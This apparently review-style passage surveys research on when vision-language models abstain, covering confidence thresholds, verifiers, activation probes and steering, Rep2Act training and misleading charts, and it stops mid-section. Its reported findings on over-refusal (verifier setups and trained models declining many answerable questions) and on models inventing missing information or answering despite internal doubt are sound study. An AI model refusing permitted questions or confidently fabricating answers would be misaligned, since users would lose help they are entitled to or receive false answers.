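A more accurate model's confidence isn't always a better guide to which of its answers are right. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than an older model, ViLBERT. But when the models used only their output probabilities to decide when to abstain, ViLBERT could answer slightly more questions (7.5%) while keeping the error rate on those answers to 1%.

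### Looking again before declining

When a model is allowed only a low error rate, it can withhold many correct answers. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024), BLIP2, an older VLM, answered fewer than 4% of questions that need common sense under a 10% risk limit, and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

The ReCoVERR method looks for more evidence before abstaining. For example, BLIP2 had low confidence that a floor had tiles of two colours, but when asked which colours they were, it answered "red and white" with high confidence. ReCoVERR uses a language model to generate up to ten such questions per round, for up to ten rounds. It keeps a reply only if the VLM's confidence in it is at least 1 − r, where r is the acceptable risk, and the reply affects how likely the original answer is to be true. If the collected replies support the original answer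 with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives that answer. Replies can also count against the original answer. One VLM gave a low-confidence answer that a bus matched the colours of the UK flag, then described the bus as yellow and blue, so ReCoVERR abstained.

With a 20% risk limit, ReCoVERR raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5 from 59.3% with a plain threshold to 72.7%, while risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. These figures imply that about a third of the additional answers were wrong, although the method is designed to keep that share to at most a fifth. Overall risk stayed under the limit only because the plain threshold's risk was below it to begin with. With a 10% limit, coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, but risk reached 11.3%. The result depends heavily on whether the VLM's confidence in the evidence is justified. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted evidence at 50% confidence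 instead of 80%, the risk of a recalibrated BLIP2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Look Again Before You Abstain* that a threshold set for one look at an image lets too many false claims through when the system looks again. Their system scores a claim such as "there is a dog" on the full image and, if the score is borderline, on five enlarged crops, then keeps the highest score. The crops can therefore raise a claim's score but never lower it, whether the claim is true or false. Running the complete procedure, crops included, on the held-out claims before setting the threshold corrects for this.

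Xu and colleagues then add a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to bound error rates. They require an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below the limit, because a low error rate on the held-out claims could be luck. To be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%, an operator who tests a single threshold needs 59 accepted claims with no errors. Testing several thresholds requires stricter bounds.

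Limiting errors this way requires the model to abstain often. On claims about which objects are present, half of them false, LLaVA-1.5 had to abstain from 82% to bring its observed error rate down to 5%, even without the extra margin needed for a guarantee. With the error rate guaranteed to stay within 10%, looking at the image again raised the share of claims it answered from 23% to 32%. The guarantee also assumes that new claims come from the same source as the held-out ones. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adapt conformal thresholds and reports higher accuracy than two fixed methods.

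In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) have the answering model zoom in on parts of the image and return these crops with its answer as evidence. A small selector then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops contain the relevant region, and whether the answer fits the crops. They trained the selector on one open model's answers, but it also works with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro because it needs no access to their internals.

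On VizWiz, whose questions come from blind photographers, asking o3 and Gemini 3 Pro to state a confidence score, without any training, gave 0% coverage at 20% risk. SIEVES raised coverage to 11.7% for o3 and 8.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but a user would still get no answer to about nine questions in ten. Its selector learned to judge crops by comparing them with marked regions that contain the evidence, so it may be better at detecting that a model looked in the wrong place than that the image lacks the evidence needed to answer.

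### Where current models get their confidence

**Token probability** is the nearest equivalent to the score that older VQA models produced. A current VLM writes its answer in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, but companies often don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities can also be misleading. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that VLMs can become overconfident in the tokens of the final answer when they reason in writing first.

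Operators can get the other common scores from any model. They can ask it to state its confidence, sample several answers and see how many agree, or show it its own answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested all three methods with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MM-AQA, along with the prompt to check the evidence before deciding whether to answer. MCC is their five-outcome version of the Matthews correlation coefficient.

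| Method | Answerable correct (%) | Unanswerable declined (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 60.7 | 5.5 | 0.113 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 49.0 | 17.3 | −0.109 |
| Own estimate of being right | 29.3 | 84.9 | 0.111 |
| Considering the evidence first | 64.3 | 62.8 | 0.334 |
| **Documents** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 60.0 | 76.6 | 0.368 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 41.4 | 69.2 | 0.083 |
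| Own estimate of being right | 35.1 | 84.7 | 0.119 |
| Considering the evidence first | 46.4 | 82.8 | 0.284 |

The figures for stated confidence and for the model's own estimate are optimistic because Madhusudhan and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested on. Claude stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The best threshold was to abstain only at 1 on the exam questions but at 4 or below on the documents, and nobody could have known this in advance. A cut-off of 3 for both would have given 0.091 on the exam questions and 0.342 on the documents.

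Stated confidence seems to be more informative on document questions than on exam questions. If Claude abstained whenever its stated confidence was 4 or below, its published abstention rates imply that it declined 77% of the unanswerable document questions and 19% of the answerable ones. Under the same rule, it declined 59% of the unanswerable exam questions and 34% of the answerable ones.

The published figures imply that the agreement method declined about 12% of the answerable exam questions and 17% of the unanswerable ones, which is slightly better than chance. Its score is negative because the coefficient also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions, not because Claude's samples agreed more when the evidence was missing. By contrast, relying on Claude's own estimate of being right led it to abstain on most questions of both kinds.

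Asking Claude to consider the evidence first worked best on the exam questions. On the documents, it made Claude too cautious, and correct answers fell from 67.3% with the plain prompt to 46.4%. This method also had an advantage over the others because its prompt told Claude that it could abstain.

Token probabilities were available only for Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, and the best-scoring threshold made the model abstain on every question. Madhusudhan and colleagues' formula gives that a score of 0. Random abstention scores below 0, so a weak but useful threshold could also have scored below 0.

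Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) does this for VLMs on visual reasoning problems. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for abstaining. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

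*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with this method had lower calibration error, but their confidence was no more closely connected to the steps behind their answers. The connection was weakest for what the models reported seeing.

### Consistent and wrong

Comparing samples reveals a model's uncertainty only if that uncertainty leads to different answers. Every sample starts from the same image and question, and only the choice of words is random. When a detail is missing and common knowledge suggests a likely value, the model can supply that value every time. For the two-bar chart with its tick labels erased, a model that assumes the bars start at zero will answer that B is 50% larger in all ten samples, because it makes the same assumption each time.

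This probably happened often on MM-AQA. For about 83% of the unanswerable exam questions, more than half of Claude's ten samples gave the same answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the method's failure to too much variation among samples, but more variation would have produced more abstentions. The answer options may also have made matching answers more likely, because they include only a few wrong answers.

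Text-only models make stable errors too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten new samples. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, agreement barely helped to tell right from wrong. In two models, a right answer had a higher agreement score than a wrong one about 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Changing the evidence tests a model's confidence better than repeating the question does. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) proposes that a usable confidence score should fall when the input gets worse, for example when a video has fewer frames. Xu and colleagues build this idea into the score itself, by taking the difference between how likely the model finds a claim with the real image and with a black one. If the model finds "the horse is brown"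 equally likely either way, it isn't basing the claim on the image, however confident it is.

A black image is less useful for checking where things are, because it makes "A is left of B" and "A is right of B" less likely by the same amount. Mirroring the image works better, since it turns a true claim about left and right into a false one. A true claim of this kind outscored a false one 77% of the time with the mirrored image, compared with 57% with the black image.

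### A second model as a verifier

Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried having one copy of a model check another's answers. A Reasoner answers the question, and a Verifier sees the question, the evidence and the answer, and either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". In a longer version, the Verifier can ask for up to three rounds of revision, and the system abstains if the two still disagree. They instruct the Verifier to look for flaws and tell it that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining".

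It followed them rather well. With Claude in both roles, the system declined between 77% and 92% of the unanswerable exam questions, depending on the prompt and the number of rounds, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 60% to between 36% and 40%. The next table compares Claude on its own with the single-round version that had the highest coefficient. The shares of answerable questions answered wrongly or declined are derived from the published figures.

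| Claude on the exam questions | Answerable correct (%) | Answerable wrong (%) | Answerable declined (%) | Unanswerable declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 61 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Considering the evidence first | 64 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| With a Verifier | 39 | 9 | 52 | 92 |

The Verifier had a lower correlation coefficient (0.287) than considering the evidence first (0.334), but it left far fewer wrong answers. It scores higher on effective reliability, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, even when that penalty only equals the credit for a right answer (about 0.13 per question, against 0.06). If the penalty is ten times the credit, both methods score below zero, so abstaining from every question would be better.

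The case for a Verifier is weaker on documents. Claude reached a coefficient of 0.430 without a Verifier, when it stated its confidence and got the warning about prison, but only 0.383 with one. Adding a Verifier raised GPT-5's coefficient from 0.197 to 0.278 on the exam questions but didn't help it on the documents. Qwen did worse with a Verifier on both the exam questions and the documents.

On the exam questions, extra rounds lowered the best coefficient from 0.287 to 0.224 for Claude and from 0.278 to 0.265 for GPT-5. With the plain prompt, they led GPT-5 to answer more questions correctly (59.1% instead of 53.6%) but decline fewer unanswerable ones (45.8% instead of 61.7%). Revision probably lets the Reasoner fix some faulty answers and make others more persuasive, but it can't recover a part of the diagram that has been covered up.

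*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes the same trade-off for spatial questions. The models it tested often got better at abstaining by becoming more cautious overall, without getting better at recognising unreliable evidence.

### Unsure of the answer, or sure there isn't one

A low score doesn't explain why an answer is likely to be wrong. Any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the probability that an answer is right is a product:

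P(right) = P(the image settles the question) × P(right, if it does).

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the faded label on a tin shows the expiry date, but only 50% sure that it has read the date correctly. For a second tin, it is only 50% sure that the date is on the visible side, but 90% sure of its reading if so. Both answers have a 45% chance of being right, so a confidence threshold treats them the same, though the two users need different advice.

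A model can also be very confident that a question has no answer, as with the question about the missing bar C. A low confidence score for the answer "50" wouldn't show that. The single-round Verifier in MM-AQA also mixes the two cases, because it is told to reply "I Don't Know" both when the evidence is missing and when the evidence is fine but the Reasoner's answer is wrong.

Whitehead and colleagues found that some of the questions their models declined were ambiguous or unanswerable. In one case, the Selector abstained from a false-premise question that the model would have answered based on the plain probability score. They also note that an earlier method for text questions failed to generalise to questions with no answer. ReCoVERR's tests excluded ambiguous and underspecified questions.

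A model may recognise that a question has no answer and still give one. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests VLMs on unanswerable scenarios, has a category for replies of the form "I don't know, but the answer is X". A threshold on the confidence in X could block such a reply, but it would also discard the useful admission that the model doesn't know. A system that scores the evidence and the answer separately could keep "I don't know" and drop X. The evidence score might come from asking the model whether the image is enough to answer the question, or from a probe on its internal activations.

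## Internal signals of answerability and training to act on them

A VLM that answers an unanswerable question will often call the same question unanswerable when asked to judge whether it can be answered. He and Chen found this with 11 models on VAD-R, their September 2026 benchmark, although the models also rejected more answerable questions when asked to judge them. Among the three closed models, most of that over-refusal came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 38.4% of the answerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini declined only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly. When asked to judge, it flagged 89.4% of them and accepted 90.1% of the answerable ones, so it could clearly tell the two kinds of question apart.

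VAD-R is mostly a test of missing visual evidence. Of its unanswerable questions, 52% are labeled as asking about a detail that is too small or coarse, 44% about something hidden, and only 9.5% about an absent object (a question can have several labels). Counting questions, the largest group, were especially hard. When answering directly, none of the 11 models declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions, although the four Qwen models declined at least two-thirds of the unanswerable questions about where things are.

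Qwen3.6-27B flagged 96.7% of the unanswerable questions under explicit judgement, but this score should be discounted because He and Chen had used the same model to approve every unanswerable question in the benchmark.

### Reading answerability from the activations

If a model can recognise an unanswerable question when asked, its internal activations may already register the problem when nobody asks. He and Chen looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. At each layer, they took the vector h at the last position of the input, just before the reply starts, and built a probe from the 1,226 training questions:

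1. Average the vectors of the answerable questions to get μ_A, and those of the unanswerable ones to get μ_U.
2. Take the direction from one average to the other, d = (μ_A − μ_U) / ‖μ_A − μ_U‖, and the midpoint between them, c = (μ_A + μ_U) / 2.
3. Score a new question by projecting its vector onto that direction: z = (h − c) · d / σ, where σ is the spread of the training questions' projections.

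A positive score puts the question on the answerable side. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for answerable questions and (1, 1) for unanswerable ones. The direction would be (1, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1), so a new vector of (2.6, 4) would score 0.6 before scaling. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both classes.

He and Chen measured how well the scores separate answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. They computed one direction from direct answering and another from explicit judgement. At layer 31, the explicit-judgement direction had an AUROC of 91.95% on explicit-judgement vectors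 and 90.01% on direct-answering vectors. Yet when answering directly, this model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions.

A probe can read a signal that the model may not use. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so it will pick up anything in the activations that correlates with the labels. Many of VAD-R's unanswerable questions are about tiny details, so the probe may partly be detecting that a question is about something small.

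Changing the prompt seems to affect more than the answerability signal. When He and Chen switched the prompt from direct answering to explicit judgement, the average vector at the final layer moved 10.33 units along the answerability direction and 91.09 units at right angles to it. They suggest the larger movement reflects the new task and the expected yes-or-no reply. They also trained the model to make its direct-answering scores match its explicit-judgement scores, which raised action accuracy by less than one percentage point over ordinary fine-tuning.

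### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether a signal affects the reply by altering the signal and checking whether the reply changes. *TRAPSBench* does this with short videos from a physics simulator. It has 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In 202 pairs, the unanswerable version has a wall that blocks the outcome from view. In 500, the video stops too early, for example while dice are still tumbling. The other 702 keep the complete video but make the question unanswerable, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

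The benchmark's metric, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS), combines accuracy on answerable videos with the difference between two abstention rates:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable − abstention on answerable)

The earlier 200-question example would score 0.60 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.15. Always answering and always abstaining both score zero.

With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292. GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 0.057 because it declined only 9% of the unanswerable items. When prompted to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 57% of the unanswerable items but only 1.9% of the answerable ones, so over-refusal can't explain the improvement.

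Models also noticed faults in the question more often than gaps in the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, declined 54.6% of the spoiled questions about the dice and similar scenes, but only 6.5% of the questions about videos that stopped early. Some of the spoiled questions are obviously absurd, so a model can reject them without watching the video.

The *TRAPSBench* team then trained probes on one kind of unanswerable item and tested them on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 57% to 91%, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the test labels to pick the best layer for each test. When the team trained and tested only on items that the model had wrongly answered, the average AUROC for each type of transfer changed by at most three points, so the probe was not just detecting when the model was about to abstain.

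In the steering experiment, the team took the direction from answerable to unanswerable at one layer. They added it to the activations while the model replied to answerable videos and subtracted it for unanswerable ones. The direction always came from a different set of items than the ones being tested. The table shows the share of questions the model declined before and after steering.

| Model | Answerable, plain prompt (%) | Answerable, told it may decline (%) | Unanswerable, plain prompt (%) | Unanswerable, told it may decline (%) |
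|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 1 | 11 → 54 | 10 → 4 | 67 → 32 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 → 17 | 25 → 39 | 47 → 40 | 78 → 70 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13 → 50 | 16 → 50 | 41 → 35 | 52 → 34 |

The signal affects abstention in both directions. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, adding it had almost no effect until the prompt allowed the model to decline, so a stronger signal alone wouldn't fix that model. The other two models didn't show such a sharp difference between prompts.

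There also seems to be more than one signal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, directions from the wall videos and their spoiled questions raised wrong abstentions on other scenes to 75%, compared with 15% for directions from the dice-like scenes. This difference makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the activations would have produced the same abstentions. It also suggests that a probe or steering method built on one kind of gap may fail on another.

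### Answers that don't depend on the image

Asadi and colleagues had found mirages when they removed images. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present, to study whether a model used the image at all. They ran each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't tell when the image was removed, they labelled the reply with the image non-mirage-like.

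To stop a probe from relying on the topic, one study reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings with different labels. On such pairs about radiology images, a linear probe on the main activations of Qwen3-VL-32B reached 72% accuracy, compared with 59% for a simple classifier that saw only the text of the reply. Across all three benchmarks, the accuracies were 61% and 52%.

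Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 96% on the radiology questions. This result is less impressive than it looks because the label comes from comparing replies with and without the image, so the probe's input already contains much of the information that defines the label.

The label is also rough, because a model may guess "yes" without an X-ray, then examine the X-ray and correctly answer "yes" again. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from false visual content that the model builds internally. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would help only with the first kind.

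### Deciding before answering

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model commit itself first. It writes a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then a short rationale, then its reply. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate correct examples of this format, and three further losses strengthen the link between the activations, the token and the reply:

- **Routing loss.** A small classifier reads the activations from the later layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. It is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 1.61 if p is 0.2.
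- **Margin loss.** Let v_A and v_U be the model's raw scores for writing A and U, and let s be 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The loss is max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)). If an unanswerable question gets v_A = 2.0 and v_U = 2.4, the model would correctly write U, but the loss is still 0.6 because the lead is too narrow.
- **Contrastive loss.** A model can write U and then answer anyway. To discourage this, He and Chen keep the correct rationale and reply fixed, flip the token, and measure the increase g in their average negative log-probability per token. The loss is max(0, 0.1 − g), so it disappears once the wrong token makes the correct continuation sufficiently less likely.

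The total is the ordinary language loss plus the routing loss, 0.2 times the margin loss, and the contrastive loss. He and Chen first train the classifier alone, then train it together with a small set of added weights in the model. The training data includes 3,406 questions from two other datasets, half of them unanswerable VizWiz questions. At the end, the system averages the classifier's probability with the one implied by the model's scores for A and U, and writes A if the result is at least 50%. (The 3B model weights the two equally. The 7B model relies mostly on its token scores.)

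On VAD-R's 300 test questions, action accuracy rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. The margin and contrastive losses helped most when used together. The 3B model reached 73.0% without either loss and about 78% with just one. With only the margin loss, 11% of the replies contradicted the token, compared with fewer than 1% with both losses.

The 3B model now declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 20 of the 150 answerable ones, up from none. Asking for an explicit judgement, with no training, gave 74.7% for the 3B model and 83.4% for the 7B model. A prompt alone could therefore provide most of the gain for the 7B model, but it produces only a yes or a no, so the system would still have to generate a reply.

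Rep2Act's gains shrink on other benchmarks. The table compares the 3B model's action accuracy with the score from always answering or always abstaining, whichever is higher.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | With Rep2Act (%) | Same treatment for every question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 56.67 | 86.33 | 50.0 |
| TUBench | 53.27 | 56.84 | 51.1 |
| UNK-VQA | 50.64 | 55.38 | 53.8 |

AUROC follows the same pattern, at 93% on VAD-R and about 57% on each of the other two. What Rep2Act learned to detect is largely specific to VAD-R's kind of question. The poor transfer isn't entirely due to the method, though, because both other benchmarks contain edited images or questions, and some of UNK-VQA's labels reflect muddled wording rather than missing evidence.

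He and Chen emphasise a better result on TUBench, where Rep2Act's average F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions was 53.3% with the benchmark's own prompts, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable and the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags. It does little to penalise over-refusal here, since flagging every question would score about 65%. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 64.9%, mostly because of the table questions, but fell from 71.4% to 68.2% on the photographs, the part most like VAD-R.

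On three standard tests of answerable questions, the trained models scored within 0.7 points of the originals. But He and Chen switched off the classifier for those tests and relied on the token scores alone, so the results don't measure how much the complete system would lower scores.

### Steering and outside signals

Dr. No, a method by Hasanov and colleagues, works without changing the model's weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from many possible ones. Hasanov and colleagues used a separate set of questions with swapped images, absent objects, false premises or deleted options to find features that were more active when LLaVA 1.6 correctly chose "Unanswerable", and others that were more active when it answered correctly.

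While the model reads the prompt, Dr. No adds the directions of the top three abstention features to the model's activations and subtracts those of the top three answering features. A gate between 0 and 1 scales this change according to how active the abstention features already are, so ordinary questions trigger little or no change. The gate is needed because applying the same change to every question would mostly produce more refusals.

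On the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, steering with the autoencoder raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. The best confidence threshold reached a harmonic mean of 37.3%, and steering with ordinary activation directions reached 38.2%, so the autoencoder added only half a point.

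On MM-UPD, Dr. No gave the best dual accuracy for mismatched images, 57.6% compared with 53.4% without steering. When the correct option was missing, it reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for a threshold on the answer's log-probability. Those questions still fit their images, so they lack the mismatch that Dr. No detects best.

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, bring in a signal from another model instead. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP-UP uses a variant that is more sensitive to small differences in wording. For an open question, it works as follows:

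1. Encode the image as v_I and the question as v_Q.
2. Multiply them element by element, u = v_I ⊙ v_Q. The sum of the entries of u is the usual CLIP similarity score, but u also preserves where the match is strong or weak.
3. Pass u through one trained linear layer to turn it into a vector the language model can read, and insert it alongside the normal input.

For multiple-choice questions, CLIP-UP combines the question with each option and makes one such vector for each combination. If no option fits the image, all the matches should be weak. During training, the target reply to a faulty question is "I cannot answer." Training changes only the linear layer, and the system leaves out the extra vector when the input isn't a question, so other tasks are unaffected.

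Vardi and colleagues suggest that CLIP-UP helps because many VLMs take detailed features of image patches from an earlier layer of their encoder, and so miss the overall summary that CLIP learns for matching images with text. They report large improvements on tests of mismatched questions. But an overall match is a poor guide to whether a detail is missing. For example, a photograph of a tin matches a question about its expiry date well even if the date is on the other side. When He and Chen applied CLIP-UP to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model's action accuracy was 55.35% on TUBench, about two points above the untrained model, and 51.17% on UNK-VQA, about half a point above. CLIP-UP also gives a fixed refusal that doesn't tell the user why the question can't be answered.

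### When training for reasoning reduces abstention

All these methods try to undo a habit that training may have created. He and Chen suspect that standard training rewards answering whether or not the evidence supports an answer. Evidence for this comes from text-only models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

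Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Letting the models reason longer raised their accuracy but generally made abstention worse. They often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain.

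Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open series of language models. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention, probably because such rewards require questions with known answers. If every training question has a known answer, the model is sometimes rewarded for guessing but never for saying "I don't know".

The evidence from visual tasks is more mixed. On *TRAPSBench*, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention on unanswerable items by 4 to 13 points, depending on the set. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined only 71.7% of the questions made unanswerable about dice and similar scenes, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary version, even though its output often expressed doubt before the answer. The effect probably depends on what the training rewarded. Reinforcement learning made small VLMs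 point out false premises more often when Kim and colleagues rewarded them for it, but the training questions included some with false premises.

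## How misleading charts change a model's answer

The methods for detecting unanswerable questions check whether the evidence needed to answer is missing. A misleading chart nearly always contains that evidence, but its design suggests a different answer. Some designs exaggerate or understate a real difference, others make it look reversed, and others suggest a pattern that isn't in the data.

### What each design distorts

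VisDeception, the set of paired charts that Mahbub and colleagues published in 2026, covers eight misleading designs. One is the truncated axis, as in the two-bar chart whose scale starts at 40. The cut can also be in the middle of the scale, or on the horizontal axis if the bars run sideways.

Bubble charts exaggerate differences between values when the designer scales each bubble's radius, rather than its area, to the value. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the bubble for 55 has 21% more area than the bubble for 50, and doubling a value quadruples its bubble's area. In three-dimensional pie and donut charts, perspective makes slices at the front look larger than equal slices at the back.

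The aspect ratio of a line chart, its height relative to its width, affects how steep a trend looks. If a straight line climbs half the height of a square chart from one side to the other, it rises at about 27 degrees. With the same numbers on the axes, halving the chart's width steepens the line to 45 degrees, and doubling the original width flattens it to about 14.

An inverted axis reverses the apparent direction of a trend. If a value rises from 20 to 80 on an axis with 0 at the top and 100 at the bottom, the line slopes down, and only someone who reads the tick labels will notice that the value went up.

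A dual-axis chart has one scale on the left and another on the right, which lets its designer line up series that have little to do with each other. Website visits might rise from 1,000 to 1,100 on a left axis that runs from 900 to 1,200, while complaints rise from 10 to 20 on a right axis that runs from 0 to 30. Both lines climb from one-third to two-thirds of the chart's height, so they overlap, even though visits grew by 10% and complaints doubled.

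The chart type can also be wrong for the data. A line that joins the sales of apples, pears and plums suggests a trend, though listing the fruit in another order could turn a rise into a fall. Conversely, bars break up a gradual change when they show something continuous, such as temperature.

On maps that shade each region by its value, readers expect darker or stronger colours to mean higher values. Disordered colours don't match this expectation, and a rainbow scale adds sharp contrasts where the values differ only slightly.

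### What the human studies found

These designs mislead people too. Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) made four deceptive charts and tested them in a crowdsourced study, *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* Ezera (2016), writing for the charting company Infogram, puts the number of participants at 330 and calls the effects "rather large". A course commentary with the same title as the study reports that a distorted aspect ratio misled people most, ahead of truncated axes, inverted axes and badly scaled areas.

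Lauer and O'Brien (2020), in *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs*, gave 329 participants a bar, a line, a pie and a bubble chart on uncontroversial topics. The deceptive versions led to misreadings for all four chart types. Neither exaggerated titles nor earlier coursework in data visualisation affected the answers.

The Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations (CALVI), a 2023 test for people, has 60 multiple-choice questions. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) counts 45 of them as questions about misleading charts. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) report in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* that people get 80% of CALVI's ordinary questions right but only 39% of those about misleading charts.

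That comparison uses different questions, so the ones about misleading charts may have been harder. CHARTOM, another test for people, asks the same question about a misleading and a faithful version of each chart. Human accuracy falls from 89% on the faithful versions to 49% on the misleading ones, which is better evidence that the misleading design causes the errors.

Whether a chart misleads also depends on what the reader wants to know from it, a point that *Characterizing Data Visualization Literacy* (2025) credits to CALVI. The truncated axis can mislead a reader who asks how much larger B is than A, but someone who asks only which is larger will still get the right answer.

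### Models on the tests for people

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on CALVI, CHARTOM and 42 misleading charts from real life. The models averaged 26.4% accuracy on the misleading charts, barely above the 25.6% expected from random guessing.

Models can score near chance without guessing. In a multiple-choice question about a misleading chart, one of the wrong options is usually the answer that the design suggests, and a model that always chose it would score zero. An average of 26% could come from models that sometimes choose the misleading option, sometimes answer correctly and sometimes misread the chart in other ways.

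Many of the models were bad at reading charts. On the faithful charts in CALVI and CHARTOM, they averaged only 52% and 48%, compared with 80% and 89% for people, and on the misleading ones they fell to 24% and 22%. Their average on the real-life charts was higher, at 34.7%. Tonglet and colleagues suspect that some of the facts were in the models' training data, since those charts date from 2022 or earlier.

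The models and the people also had trouble with different designs. People scored 91.5% on charts that show quantities as areas, while the models scored 7.4%. On charts with dual axes, people scored 16.1% and the models scored 35.5%. A designer therefore can't assume that a chart that fools people will also fool a model, or that a warning written for people will cover the designs that mislead models.

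### The same data drawn twice

If a model gets half of the faithful charts wrong, a wrong answer about a misleading chart may have nothing to do with the chart's design. VisDeception therefore compares each model's answers on faithful and misleading versions of the same chart. Mahbub and colleagues took the data for these pairs from ChartQA, a standard benchmark built on real-world charts. The model gets the same question about both versions, with no hint that anything may be wrong, and picks one of seven ordered options.

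The questions are about the feature that each design distorts. For example, the question for an inverted axis is "How would you describe the overall trend of the line?" and the options range from 1 (a strong decrease) to 7 (a strong increase), with 4 meaning no clear trend.

The Deception Score measures how much further from the correct option the misleading chart pushes the model. For N pairs of charts, it is

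Deception Score = (1/N) Σ ( |Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ| ),

where Gᵢ is the correct option for pair i, Oᵢ is the model's reply to the faithful chart and Mᵢ is its reply to the misleading one. Suppose the correct option is 3, and the model picks 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one. It was off by 1 and is now off by 3, so the pair contributes 2. A model that picks 6 both times contributes nothing, because it was already wrong without the design's help.

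A pair can contribute anything from −6 to 6, but the extremes are possible only if the correct option is at one end of the scale. If the correct option is 4, no reply can be off by more than 3. A design's score therefore depends partly on where its correct answers lie on the scale, which makes small differences between designs hard to interpret.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of its image pairs and model replies. It describes 100 pairs for each of the eight designs, which makes 800 pairs and 1,600 images, but it also refers to 1,600 pairs. Ten models answering once per image would give 16,000 replies, and a two-agent remedy doubles that to the 32,000 in the abstract. The paper also gives a total of 48,000, which matches neither figure. The methods section lists three InternVL models that are missing from the results, and the results include a Qwen model that the methods section doesn't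 list.

### Which designs add the most error

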